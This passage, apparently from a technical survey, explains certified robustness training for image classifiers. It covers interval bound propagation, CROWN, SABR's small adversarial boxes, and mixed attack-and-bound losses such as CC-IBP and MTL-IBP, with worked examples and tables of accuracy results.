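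Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so they used two approximations. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at pairs of weight settings, θ + z and θ − z, and moves θ towards the one with the lower loss in each pair. It needs no derivatives, so it works with any relaxation, but with 256 evaluations per step some runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards, even for networks with a few thousand weights. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the gradients at just two shifted points. This only doubles the computation, but CROWN bounds are already slow to compute. Their timings imply about 350 GPU-hours for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, compared with one hour for IBP.

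With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at both the small and the large radius. The comparison is not quite fair, since PGPE started from PGD-trained networks, which intervals fit very badly. However, RGS started from the usual initial weights, and on MNIST at 0.1 it too put CROWN ahead, with 91.88% certified accuracy against 90.46% for IBP. Results for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network show how far this goes (natural accuracy first, then certified accuracy):

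| Training method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% / 45.36% | 41.05% / 29.12% |
| Small boxes around attacks | 66.73% / 52.11% | 43.30% / 29.50% |
| Mixed attack and bound loss | 67.03% / 53.81% | 44.53% / 29.62% |
| CROWN | 65.43% / 53.16% | – |
| CROWN with RGS | 67.88% / 54.91% | 40.10% / 25.25% |
| CROWN with RGS, starting from the IBP network | – | 41.66% / 29.25% |

Smoothed CROWN training was the best method for this network at 2/255, but most of its lead over IBP remained without smoothing. At 8/255 it fell well behind unless it started from an IBP-trained network. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require the strong constraint that intervals impose, which is consistent with the high propagation tightness of the best networks at 8/255.

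The method also has not overtaken box-based training overall, because CROWN is still too computationally demanding for CNN7. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Balauca and colleagues trained this way has 1.25 million parameters and reached 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255. That is more than the 55.99% they list for IBP on the much larger CNN7, but less than the 62.84% that Mao and colleagues obtained by training CNN7 on small boxes.

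The success of RGS also makes it less certain how much the jumps matter. Near w = 0 in the one-weight example, the bound has slope 0 on the left and 1 on the right. RGS averages these slopes to about one half and pushes w to the right, even though the averaged bound falls steeply in that direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that averaging gradients cannot detect jumps in general. PGPE detects them, but it beat RGS only on the smallest network tested, with about 1,100 weights. There, on MNIST at 0.1, CROWN training certified 68.47% without smoothing, 82.66% with RGS and 85.00% with PGPE. Sensitivity may therefore be the larger obstacle in bigger networks, although PGPE's short training runs make the comparison uncertain.

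### What certifiable networks can represent

Better optimisation can help only if there are networks that can be certified with intervals, and in principle there are many. An earlier theorem shows that, for any continuous function and any chosen error, some ReLU network has interval bounds that match the function's true range over every box to within that error. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the rounded arithmetic that computers use, where the match can be exact. So if a robust classifier exists for a task, there is also a network that makes the same predictions and can be certified with intervals. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find this network.

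*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that there are three points on a line for which no ReLU network allows intervals to prove every robustness requirement consistent with the labels. This is compatible with the earlier theorem because the requirements include regions that come arbitrarily close to touching. The network's output must pass through zero between two such regions, so even a tiny error in the bounds defeats some of the proofs. The difficulty disappears in floating-point arithmetic, where there is a smallest gap between neighbouring numbers.

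Exact bounds in real arithmetic are much harder to achieve. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied which functions a ReLU network can compute in such a way that a given relaxation is exact on every box. For functions of one variable, tighter relaxations have a real advantage. Intervals can be exact for any piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|, which the linear relaxations can handle. With two variables, every relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time fails even on the maximum of x and y. One way to write it is

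max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

For x and y between 0 and 1, the function's true upper limit is 1. Interval bounds give 2, and the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU gives 1.5. Writing the function as a different ReLU network can't make these bounds exact on every box.

Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can avoid this limit. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that every continuous piecewise linear function can be expressed by a network that a strong relaxation of this kind bounds exactly. Their construction is not practical because it requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. They leave training with such relaxations to future work.

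Intervals remain the standard choice for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to their favourable optimisation properties, though it says tighter relaxations are preferred for complete verification. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training are based on IBP.

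## Training on small boxes around attacks

IBP bounds the network's output over the whole allowed region, which greatly reduces natural accuracy. Adversarial training uses one point of that region per image, and almost nothing can be proved about the resulting network. Müller and colleagues designed SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) as a compromise between the two. It finds an attack, draws a small box around it and trains on interval bounds for that box alone.

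### The method step by step

For a training image x and perturbation radius ε, SABR does the following.

1. Run PGD from a random point in the allowed region. Müller and colleagues use eight steps. Each of the first four moves every pixel value by half of ε, and the step size falls tenfold after the fourth step and again after the seventh.
2. Set the radius of the small box to λε. The subselection ratio λ is a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same throughout training.
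3. Move the attack point inward, by clipping each of its pixel values to within (1 − λ)ε of the original value. A box of radius λε around the new point then lies entirely inside the allowed region.
4. Propagate intervals through the network, starting from the small box, to get a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival.
5. Put these bounds into the cross-entropy loss and update the weights.

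The clipping moves no pixel value by more than λε, so the small box still contains the original attack point. A smaller input box also never gives looser intervals than a larger one that contains it. Therefore

loss at the attack ≤ loss on the small box ≤ loss on the full box

The true worst-case loss also lies between the two outer quantities, but it may be above or below the middle one.

At λ = 1, the clipping moves the attack back to x and the small box is the full box, so SABR is the same as IBP. At λ = 0, the box shrinks to the attack point, where the interval bounds equal the network's outputs, so SABR is the same as adversarial training.

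The rest of the recipe comes from Shi and colleagues, including their initial weights, their warm-up penalties (computed on the small boxes) and the gradual increase of ε from 0. SABR takes longer to train than IBP because it runs an attack. In the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues found that SABR took about twice as long as IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and nearly four times as long at 8/255.

### A small box in the two-neuron network

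The two-neuron network used earlier to illustrate intervals has the margin 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The margin's true minimum is 1, but interval arithmetic over the full box gives a lower bound of −1.

Take λ = 0.25 and suppose that PGD ends at (1, 1), where the margin is 1. The small box has radius 0.25, so clipping moves its centre to (0.75, 0.75) and each input ranges over [0.5, 1]. Then x₁ + x₂ lies in [1, 2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [1, 2] and [0, 0.5], and the margin is at least

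3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5

The training loss is 0.47, compared with 0.31 at the true worst case and 1.31 for the full box. For any λ, the same calculation gives a bound of 1 − 2λ, which falls linearly from the attack's value of 1 at λ = 0 to IBP's value of −1 at λ = 1.

This works because the attack succeeded. If PGD starts where x₁ is below −|x₂|, a quarter of the square, both ReLUs are off, so the margin's gradient is zero and the attack never moves. If it starts at (−0.8, 0), for example, the small box covers x₁ from −1 to −0.5 and x₂ from −0.25 to 0.25. Both neurons stay off over this box, so the margin bound is 3 and the loss is 0.05, far below the true worst-case loss of 0.31. SABR's loss therefore estimates the worst-case loss but does not bound it.

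Müller and colleagues checked the estimate's accuracy on small MNIST networks, for which an exact solver could find the true worst-case margin. On the first 100 test images, at radius 0.1 and with λ = 0.1, the small-box bounds often missed the true worst case, but on average they were closer to it than either full interval bounds or a PGD attack with many more steps and restarts.

Müller and colleagues reduced the bounds further with ReLU shrinking, but only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When a ReLU's input interval [l, u] contains zero, shrinking replaces the usual output interval [0, u] with [0, 0.8u]. Stable ReLUs are unchanged. In the example, only the second neuron is unstable, so its interval becomes [0, 0.4] and the margin bound rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But that neuron can output values above 0.4, such as 0.5 at the input (1, 0.5), so with shrinking the loss is not a strict bound even for the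 small box.

### How boxes grow

Why should a smaller box leave the network more accurate? Müller and colleagues begin by splitting the loss. Suppose interval propagation gives the lead over rival j a centre c_j and a radius r_j. The lower bound on this lead is c_j − r_j, and the loss is

ln(1 + sum over rivals j of exp(r_j − c_j))

If some lower bound is negative, the rival with the largest r_j − c_j contributes the most to the sum. The loss exceeds that rival's r_j − c_j by at most ln n, where n is the number of classes (ln n is about 2.3 for ten classes). So training can lower the loss by raising c_j or reducing r_j.

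The centre c_j is close to the network's actual margin at the middle of the box, because only unstable ReLUs shift it and a certifiably trained network has few of them. Raising c_j therefore improves accuracy at that point. Reducing the radius r_j improves robustness by making the output less sensitive to the input. These aims conflict, because a network that is insensitive to small changes can't use fine detail that would help it classify. In the two-neuron network, the margin has centre 1 and radius 2 over the full box, and centre 1.25 and radius 0.75 over the small one. Because the radius is smaller over the small box, training need not sacrifice as much accuracy to reduce it.

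The layers determine how quickly the output radius shrinks as λ shrinks. A linear layer multiplies the radius by the same factor whatever the size of the box. In a SABR network trained for 2/255, this factor averaged 0.7 in the first layer and 34 in the last. In a PGD-trained network, the averages were 4.6 and 40.

A ReLU is more complicated. If its input interval has centre c and radius r, its output radius is

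- 0 if c ≤ −r, because the neuron is off over the whole box
- (c + r)/2 if c is between −r and r, because the neuron is unstable
- r if c ≥ r, because the neuron is on over the whole box

Now average over many neurons or images, whose centres follow some distribution with density p. Let R(r) be the mean output radius. Differentiating twice gives

R′(r) = ½ · P(−r < c < r) + P(c > r)

R″(r) = ½ · (p(−r) − p(r))

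If the centres are spread symmetrically around zero, the second derivative is zero and a ReLU always halves the average radius. Shi and colleagues relied on this when they chose their initial weights. The symmetry assumption describes an untrained network fairly well, but after training more ReLUs are off than on.

The box growth theorem covers the trained case, assuming that a centre at −z is more likely than one at +z for every positive z. Then R″ is positive everywhere, so the mean output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius. Shrinking the input box therefore reduces the mean output radius by a larger proportion than the input radius.

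For example, let three quarters of the centres be spread evenly over [−1, 0] and the remaining quarter over [0, 1]. For r up to 1, the mean output radius is

R(r) = r/4 + r²/8

An input radius of 1 gives a mean output radius of 0.375, while an input radius of 0.1 gives 0.026. Shrinking the input box to a tenth of its size therefore shrinks the average output box to about 7% of its size. For very small boxes, the ratio of mean output radius to input radius approaches 1/4, the share of neurons that are on. The reduction beyond a proportional one is modest in one layer, but it can build up over several layers.

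The condition on the centres must hold at every distance from zero, so a majority of inactive neurons does not guarantee it. The theorem also concerns one ReLU layer with a fixed distribution of centres, while training on a different box size changes the weights and therefore the distribution. The theorem thus gives a reason to expect small boxes to put less pressure on the network, but it does not predict a gain in accuracy.

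Müller and colleagues also measured the growth in whole networks by computing the interval loss for boxes of increasing size. The loss rose roughly exponentially with the radius for networks trained with IBP or SABR, but only slightly faster than linearly for a PGD-trained network. They attribute the slower growth to the large share of unstable ReLUs in the PGD-trained network, since a very wide box makes nearly every ReLU unstable and the growth factor then stays near one half.

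### SABR's results

Müller and colleagues trained the usual CNN7 and certified it with MN-BaB, a complete verifier based on branch and bound. The table gives natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The IBP results are the ones Shi and colleagues published the year before.

| Test | λ | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 99.23% / 98.22% | 98.84% / 97.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 98.75% / 93.40% | 97.67% / 93.10% |
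| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 66.84% / 52.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 52.38% / 35.13% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 28.85% / 20.46% | 25.92% / 17.87% |

SABR's largest gain by far was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it improved natural accuracy by 12 percentage points and certified accuracy by 10. The small box had a radius of only 0.2/255 in that setting. At 8/255 the best λ was much higher, at 0.7, and the gain was much smaller. This agrees with the finding that networks for large radii need to fit intervals closely.

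At 2/255, IBP-R, which uses a weak interval penalty, was a stronger competitor than IBP. It was only about one point behind SABR on each measure, but it did much worse at 8/255. Earlier methods tended to do well at either small or large radii, while SABR did well at both.

Part of SABR's advantage in certified accuracy came from using a stronger verifier than the one behind the published IBP figures. When Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on the IBP network for 8/255, it certified 35.30% of the test images, against 35.25% for a SABR network checked in the same comparison. SABR still led by about three points in natural accuracy at this radius. They also list results for SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change under the ℓ∞ norm. SortNet was clearly better than SABR at 8/255, with 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy, but well behind it at 2/255, with 67.72%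 and 56.94%.

These results are from 2022, and better tuning has since improved most of them. With the same CNN7, Kaulen and colleagues report that SABR networks reach 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 40.61% natural and 28.86% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. However, they tuned on the test set, as is common in this field.

### Where the box goes

A smaller box imposes a weaker constraint wherever it lies, so any small box might work. Müller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with λ = 0.05, changing one part of the method at a time and certifying the first 1,000 test images.

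| Variant | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Box centred on the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Box at a random place in the allowed region | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Box placed by a weak one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Attack point not moved inward | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds instead of intervals | 80.3% | 56.7% |

Certified accuracy falls by more than half when the small box is placed without using the attack. A weak attack recovers most of the loss, so the box does not have to sit exactly at the worst point. Moving the attack point inward, which keeps the box inside the allowed region, seems to matter little. Certified accuracy was 0.9 points higher without this step, but that is nine images out of 1,000 and could easily be chance.

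In the last row, training with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds produced a network that the same verifier could certify on fewer images, which is the paradox of certified training on a smaller scale.

Other methods place the small box differently or add a term to the loss. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, consider an attacker who must choose one change and apply it to many images. For each training image, they take the attacks found for the other images in the batch, apply those changes to this image and put a small box around each result. They leave out the image's own attack, since a change that fools only one image is of little use to such an attacker. This constrains the network less than SABR does, and natural accuracy was up to 10.3% higher than with existing certified training methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust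 Teachers* keeps SABR's box and adds a loss term that uses intervals to limit how far the network's internal features can move, anywhere in the box, from those of an adversarially trained teacher network.

### What the size of the box changes

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and certified each with three verifiers of increasing strength: plain intervals, DeepPoly (which uses linear bounds similar to CROWN's) and MN-BaB. As λ fell, natural and adversarial accuracy rose. At λ = 1 the verifiers gave almost the same certified accuracy. With smaller boxes they diverged:

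- Under intervals, certified accuracy dropped quickly, even though the networks had trained on interval bounds.
- Under DeepPoly it dropped more slowly, but it did not benefit from the networks' higher accuracy.
- Under MN-BaB it first rose and then fell, once the boxes were too small to make the network certifiable.

The best λ therefore depends on the verifier. The pattern held at both radii and was stronger in a narrower network, which is more easily harmed by an excessive constraint.

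The CTBENCH results show how much the verifiers' results can differ. The networks are Mao and colleagues' own tuned versions for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and each column gives the share of test images that one verifier certified.

| Training | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |

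For the SABR network, interval bounds fail to certify four fifths of the images that can be certified. But with the complete verifier, only about two percent of the test set is neither certified nor successfully attacked.

Counts of unstable ReLUs help explain how both can be true. In the original experiments at 2/255, intervals over the full region marked 3.67% of the SABR network's ReLUs as unstable, three times the share in the IBP network but far below the share in the PGD-trained network. The true share is lower. Mao and colleagues sampled inputs from the allowed region and saw 1.37% of the ReLUs in their SABR network switch, while intervals marked 2.82% as unstable. For IBP, the figures were 0.97% and 1.26%. So a SABR network has only slightly more ReLUs that a verifier really needs to split than an IBP network does, and intervals have difficulty with it mostly because their bounds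 are loose.

On unperturbed images, 35.9% of the SABR network's ReLUs were active, nearly as high a share as in the PGD-trained network and well above that in the IBP network.

Müller and colleagues also compared the gradient of each method's training loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss, using one trained IBP network and one trained SABR network (λ = 0.05). They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, the similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR. For the loss on attacked images, it was 0.80 for IBP and 0.91 for SABR. A step that reduces SABR's loss is therefore more likely to improve natural accuracy as well than a step that reduces IBP's. They tested only finished networks, so the difference may not have held throughout training.

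In their study of interval training, Mao and colleagues varied λ on CNN7 at 2/255. As λ fell from 1, propagation tightness dropped sharply, while natural and certified accuracy both improved until λ reached about 0.4, by which point tightness was below one half. Tightness depends mainly on the box size λε, so a SABR network trained for a large radius with a small λ has about the same low tightness as an IBP network trained for a small radius.

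### Proving robustness after training

A low enough IBP loss on an image proves the network robust there, but a low SABR loss proves nothing about the inputs outside the small box, which make up nearly all of the allowed region. For a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 0.1, the small box has a tenth of the region's width in each of 3,072 dimensions, so covering the region would take 10³⁰⁷² such boxes. Bounding each one separately is therefore infeasible. That approach is possible for some other attacks, such as stickers placed on part of an image, where the number of pieces grows only in proportion to the size of the image.

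However, the certificates are valid whatever loss was used in training, because the verifier checks the full region of radius ε around each test image after training, using the final weights. If an attack failed during training or the small box missed the worst case, the network may be less robust and the verifier may certify fewer images, but it won't issue a false certificate. ReLU shrinking doesn't affect the certificates' validity either, because verification doesn't use it.

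The SABR network in the last table depends much more on a slow verifier than the IBP network does. With intervals alone, the IBP network would lose less than two points of certified accuracy, while the SABR network would lose 51. Mao and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train the SABR network and 44 hours to certify it. Full verification of the IBP network took 36 hours, so the total time was not very different, but most of that verification was optional. This matters most if a system has to certify new images as they arrive, because a limit of 1,000 seconds per image is then far too long.

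The dependence also makes λ harder to choose. Kaulen and colleagues found that λ was among the most influential settings for both natural and certified accuracy in all their SABR experiments, so it needs careful tuning. But complete verification is too slow to run on every candidate network, so they searched with faster verifiers and used α,β-CROWN only on the most promising networks. Among those SABR networks, the ranking by CROWN agreed only moderately with the final ranking at 2/255, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (where 1 means the same order). On TinyImageNet the correlation was 0.39, though that figure comes from only seven networks.

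For the SABR networks at 2/255, lowering the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total time from 1,585 to 227 hours and did not change the set of best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research on IBP-based training should now aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

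## Losses that mix an attack with a bound

SABR shrinks the box to obtain a loss between the attack loss and the full interval bound loss. Other methods combine attacks and bounds without a small box. Some attack a hidden layer instead of the image, while the simplest take a weighted average of the two losses. With careful tuning, the weighted averages do about as well as SABR, which casts doubt on the original explanation of why small boxes work.

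### Attacks on hidden layers

Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev introduced COLT in 2020. It computes a relaxation, a set containing everything the first few layers can output over the allowed region, then runs an attack that searches this set for the point that most raises the loss of the remaining layers. Some points in the set correspond to no allowed image, so the remaining layers must withstand more than a real attacker could do. This makes the network easier to certify with a similar relaxation. COLT trains in stages, moving the attack deeper into the network at each stage.

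On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% natural and 60.5% certified accuracy, according to figures that De Palma and colleagues collected. At 8/255 it certified 27.5% of test images, compared with about 35% for IBP.

IBP-R, which De Palma and others introduced in 2022, keeps the attack at the input and adds a penalty for unstable neurons. If intervals place a ReLU's input in [l, u], with l below zero and u above it, the penalty is

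u · |l|

and a stable ReLU adds nothing. This product is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line joining its end points, which is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Reducing the penalty therefore tightens the relaxation that a verifier will use. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, both ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 2], so each neuron adds 4.

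IBP-R also attacks over a larger region than it has to certify, using a radius of 4.2/255 for a target of 2/255. Like COLT, it did well at 2/255 but poorly at 8/255, where IBP-R certified 27.55%. Its penalty acts on each neuron separately, and no term in its loss bounds the margin.

TAPS, which Yuhao Mao and others introduced in 2023, divides the network at a hidden layer. Interval arithmetic through the first part turns the allowed region into a box of possible values at that layer. PGD then attacks the second part by searching this box for the values that most reduce the correct class's lead, with a separate search for each rival class. The loss uses the leads that PGD finds, and its gradient also flows back through the interval bounds, so both parts are trained together.

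Intervals make the box too large, which can produce a lead lower than any allowed image would give. PGD can miss the worst point in the box, which makes the lead too high. These opposite errors partly cancel, but they may differ in size, so the loss may be above or below the true worst case.

The two-neuron network is too shallow to benefit from TAPS. If TAPS splits it after the ReLUs, each neuron's interval is [0, 2] and only a linear layer remains. PGD easily finds the corner (2, 2), where the margin is −1, exactly the interval bound. The errors can cancel only if the second part is complex enough for an attack to miss the worst point.

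STAPS uses the same method but starts from a small box around an attack, as SABR does. At 2/255 it reached 79.76% natural and 62.98% certified accuracy, about the same as the original SABR network. It is slow, partly because it needs a search for each class. Its published training time for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 39 hours, compared with five hours for the weighted averages described next, though on different hardware.

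### The definition of an expressive loss

De Palma and colleagues proposed that the best of these methods succeed because one parameter can set their loss anywhere between the attack loss and the bound loss. They call such a loss expressive. For a given network, image and attack, a loss with mixing coefficient α is expressive if

- at α = 0 it equals the attack loss
- at α = 1 it equals the bound loss
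- it changes continuously and never falls as α rises from 0 to 1
- for every α in this range it lies between the attack loss and the bound loss.

The requirement to lie in between already follows from the other conditions.

SABR's loss is expressive when α is the subselection ratio λ. TAPS's loss isn't, because moving its dividing layer from the input to the output takes the loss from the attack loss to the bound loss in only a few large steps. IBP-R's loss isn't expressive either, because a heavier penalty never turns it into the bound loss. The original IBP recipe also isn't expressive, because it mixes the bound loss with the loss on the clean image instead of the attack loss.

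The argument for expressiveness is that the best balance between attack and bound depends on the verifier and the radius, as the best λ does for SABR. To test whether an adjustable balance is enough by itself, De Palma and colleagues designed three losses about as simple as the definition allows. All three bound the network over the full allowed region and keep α constant during training.

CC-IBP (for convex combinations) mixes the correct class's leads before computing the loss. For each rival class j it takes

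mixed lead_j = (1 − α) · (lead over j at the attack) + α · (interval bound on the lead over j)

and puts the mixed leads into the cross-entropy loss. The mixed lead slides from the attack's value down to the bound as α rises, and cross-entropy rises when a lead falls, so the loss meets the conditions.

MTL-IBP (for multi-task learning) mixes the losses themselves:

loss = (1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (bound loss)

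Exp-IBP mixes their logarithms, which puts α in the exponents:

loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) · (bound loss)^α

### The losses in the two-neuron network

Suppose PGD has found the corner (1, 1) of the two-neuron network's input box. The margin there is 1, the true minimum over the box, and the interval bound is −1. With one rival class, the loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The table uses α = 0.25.

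| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack loss | margin 1 | 0.313 |
| Bound loss | margin −1 | 1.313 |
| CC-IBP | margin 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · (−1) = 0.5 | 0.474 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.75 · 0.313 + 0.25 · 1.313 | 0.563 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.313^0.75 · 1.313^0.25 | 0.448 |

At the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as high as the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is a convex function of the leads, and at least as high as the Exp-IBP loss because a weighted arithmetic mean is never below the corresponding geometric mean. With a single rival class, Exp-IBP is always the lowest of the three, but with several rivals it can exceed CC-IBP.

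CC-IBP gives the same value as SABR with λ = 0.25, but this is a coincidence. The mixed margin is 1 − 2α by construction, whereas the small-box margin is 1 − 2λ only because this tiny network's interval bound falls linearly as the box grows. In deeper networks trained for certification, the interval loss rises much faster than linearly.

Even here, SABR and the mixed losses differ when the attack fails. The mixed losses always include the bound over the full region, so part of the penalty remains. In the earlier example, the failed attack leaves the margin at 3, and SABR's loss is 0.05. CC-IBP mixes the margin of 3 with the bound of −1 to get 2, for a loss of 0.13. Exp-IBP gives a loss of 0.11 and MTL-IBP gives 0.36.

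The same α also weights the attack and the bound differently in each loss. For the successful attack above, with α = 0.25, a small improvement in the attack margin reduces the CC-IBP loss three times as much as an equal improvement in the interval bound. The ratio is 4.6 for Exp-IBP but only 1.1 for MTL-IBP, because the loss curve is steeper at the bound than at the attack margin. This helps explain why De Palma and colleagues chose such different coefficients for CIFAR-10 at 2/255: 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

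They also point out that CC-IBP puts little weight on certifying against a class when the attack is far from causing that misclassification. If the attack margin in the example were 5 instead of 1, a slight improvement in the bound would reduce CC-IBP's loss by only about a thirteenth as much. The reduction in MTL-IBP's loss would not change.

### What the simple losses achieved

De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 with each loss, using the initial weights and warm-up penalties of Shi and colleagues. In most settings they used a one-step attack that jumps to the edge of the allowed region. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they used eight steps and, following IBP-R, let the attack search a radius of 4.2/255 while computing the bounds at 2/255. An attack that can leave the allowed region no longer gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so in that setting the losses don't strictly satisfy the definition.

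The table shows natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second. ImageNet64 is the 1,000-class ImageNet with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The last column gives results for SABR networks that De Palma and colleagues tuned themselves.

| Test | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP | SABR, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.09% / 63.78% | 80.11% / 63.24% | 80.61% / 61.65% | 79.69% / 63.33% |
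| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.71% / 35.27% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 53.97% / 35.04% | 57.23% / 33.47% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 38.61% / 26.39% | 37.56% / 26.09% | 38.71% / 26.18% | 38.68% / 25.85% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 19.62% / 11.87% | 20.15% / 12.13% | 22.73% / 13.30% | 20.33% / 12.39% |

No earlier ReLU network had a better combination of natural and certified accuracy on any of these tests, though the specialised SortNet architecture remained ahead at 8/255. The largest improvements were on TinyImageNet, where the best earlier method, STAPS, had 28.98% natural and 22.16% certified accuracy.

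Tuning accounts for much of that improvement. For SABR on TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues reduced λ from 0.4 to 0.01 and strengthened the penalty on large weights, which raised natural accuracy by almost ten points over the original network and certified accuracy by more than five. SABR performed about as well as the new losses once they had tuned it the same way.

Small differences in the table don't establish a ranking. When De Palma and colleagues repeated the CC-IBP training for 8/255, certified accuracy ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%, a wider spread than the differences between the three new losses in that row. On ImageNet64, full verification was so slow that they attempted it only for networks with α of at least 0.05. This favoured Exp-IBP, whose loss is lower than the others' at that value. They also chose the settings using the same images they report accuracy on, except for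 the SABR networks on CIFAR-10.

Fan and Li had already added an attack loss to an interval loss in 2021, using equal weights, as a baseline within a staged training procedure like COLT's. Using intervals for verification at 8/255, they certified 26.22%, while MTL-IBP with the same equal weights certified about 34.6%. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to Fan and Li's staged procedure and to their own use of the newer initialisation and penalties.

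The attack matters much more at the small radius than at the large one. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image with the clean one in CC-IBP, certified accuracy at 2/255 dropped from 63.78% to 38.80%, even though they had raised α to make the network easier to certify. At 8/255 it fell only from 35.27% to 33.21%, and natural accuracy rose by four points. The strength of the attack had little effect at 2/255, where a one-step attack gave 62.94% certified accuracy, less than a point below the eight-step attack.

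At 2/255, intervals alone certify 0.00% of test images for all three networks, although each network trained partly on interval bounds. Adding CROWN raises the share to 52.37% for the CC-IBP network, and branch and bound raises it to 63.78%. The interval term evidently keeps the network simple enough for these stronger methods to verify. At 8/255, where all three losses use α = 0.5, intervals certify 34.02% of images for the CC-IBP network, nearly as many as branch and bound.

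Varying α had much the same effect as varying SABR's box size. Exp-IBP was hard to tune at 2/255 because only α values in a narrow range around 0.1 gave good results.

### Whether a closer estimate gives a better network

Müller and colleagues designed small boxes to estimate the worst-case loss more accurately, assuming that a better estimate would give a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this assumption with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They set aside 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained on the rest, with five values of α for each radius. They compared each network's training loss with its worst-case loss on 100 of the held-out images. Computing the true worst case is infeasible for CNN7, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each lead and used the resulting bounds.

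For each method and radius, they picked the value of α that gave the lowest sum of ordinary loss and estimated worst-case loss, and the value that gave the training loss closest to the estimated worst-case loss. They then retrained with each value on the full training set and measured accuracy on the test set.

| Method and radius | α with the lowest total loss | α with the closest estimate |
|---|---|---|
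| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 0.01: 79.95% / 63.70% | 0.003: 81.93% / 61.12% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 0.007: 79.26% / 63.33% | 0.003: 79.86% / 62.43% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.01: 79.69% / 63.33% | 0.003: 81.48% / 60.01% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 0.5: 53.62% / 35.11% | 0.7: 51.45% / 35.29% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 0.3: 57.15% / 33.84% | 0.3: 57.15% / 33.84% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.4: 57.23% / 33.47% | 0.7: 51.95% / 35.01% |

In five of the six cases, the α that gave the most accurate estimate was different from the α that gave the lowest total loss. At 2/255, the preferred networks had trained on a loss above the estimated worst case, and at 8/255, they had trained on a loss below it. The result for 2/255 is firmer because branch and bound gives an upper limit on the true worst-case loss. A training loss above that limit is certainly too high, but one below it might still be close to the true value.

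The practical difference is modest. Neither network beats the other on both accuracies in any of the five cases. At 2/255 the closer estimate gave higher natural and lower certified accuracy, and their sum changed by at most 1.5 points. At 8/255 the sum fell by 2.0 points for CC-IBP and 3.7 for SABR. So estimating the worst case accurately doesn't severely reduce accuracy, but it isn't a reliable way to find the best α.

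The SABR runs at 2/255 are more direct evidence against the original argument. De Palma and colleagues placed the small boxes inside a region of radius 4.2/255, so a box could lie well outside the region that the certificate has to cover and contain no allowed images. Yet the resulting network, with 79.69% natural and 63.33% certified accuracy, was slightly better on both measures than the original SABR network. They conclude that SABR's performance depends on being able to adjust the balance between attack and bound, rather than on choosing a part of the allowed region that contains the worst input.

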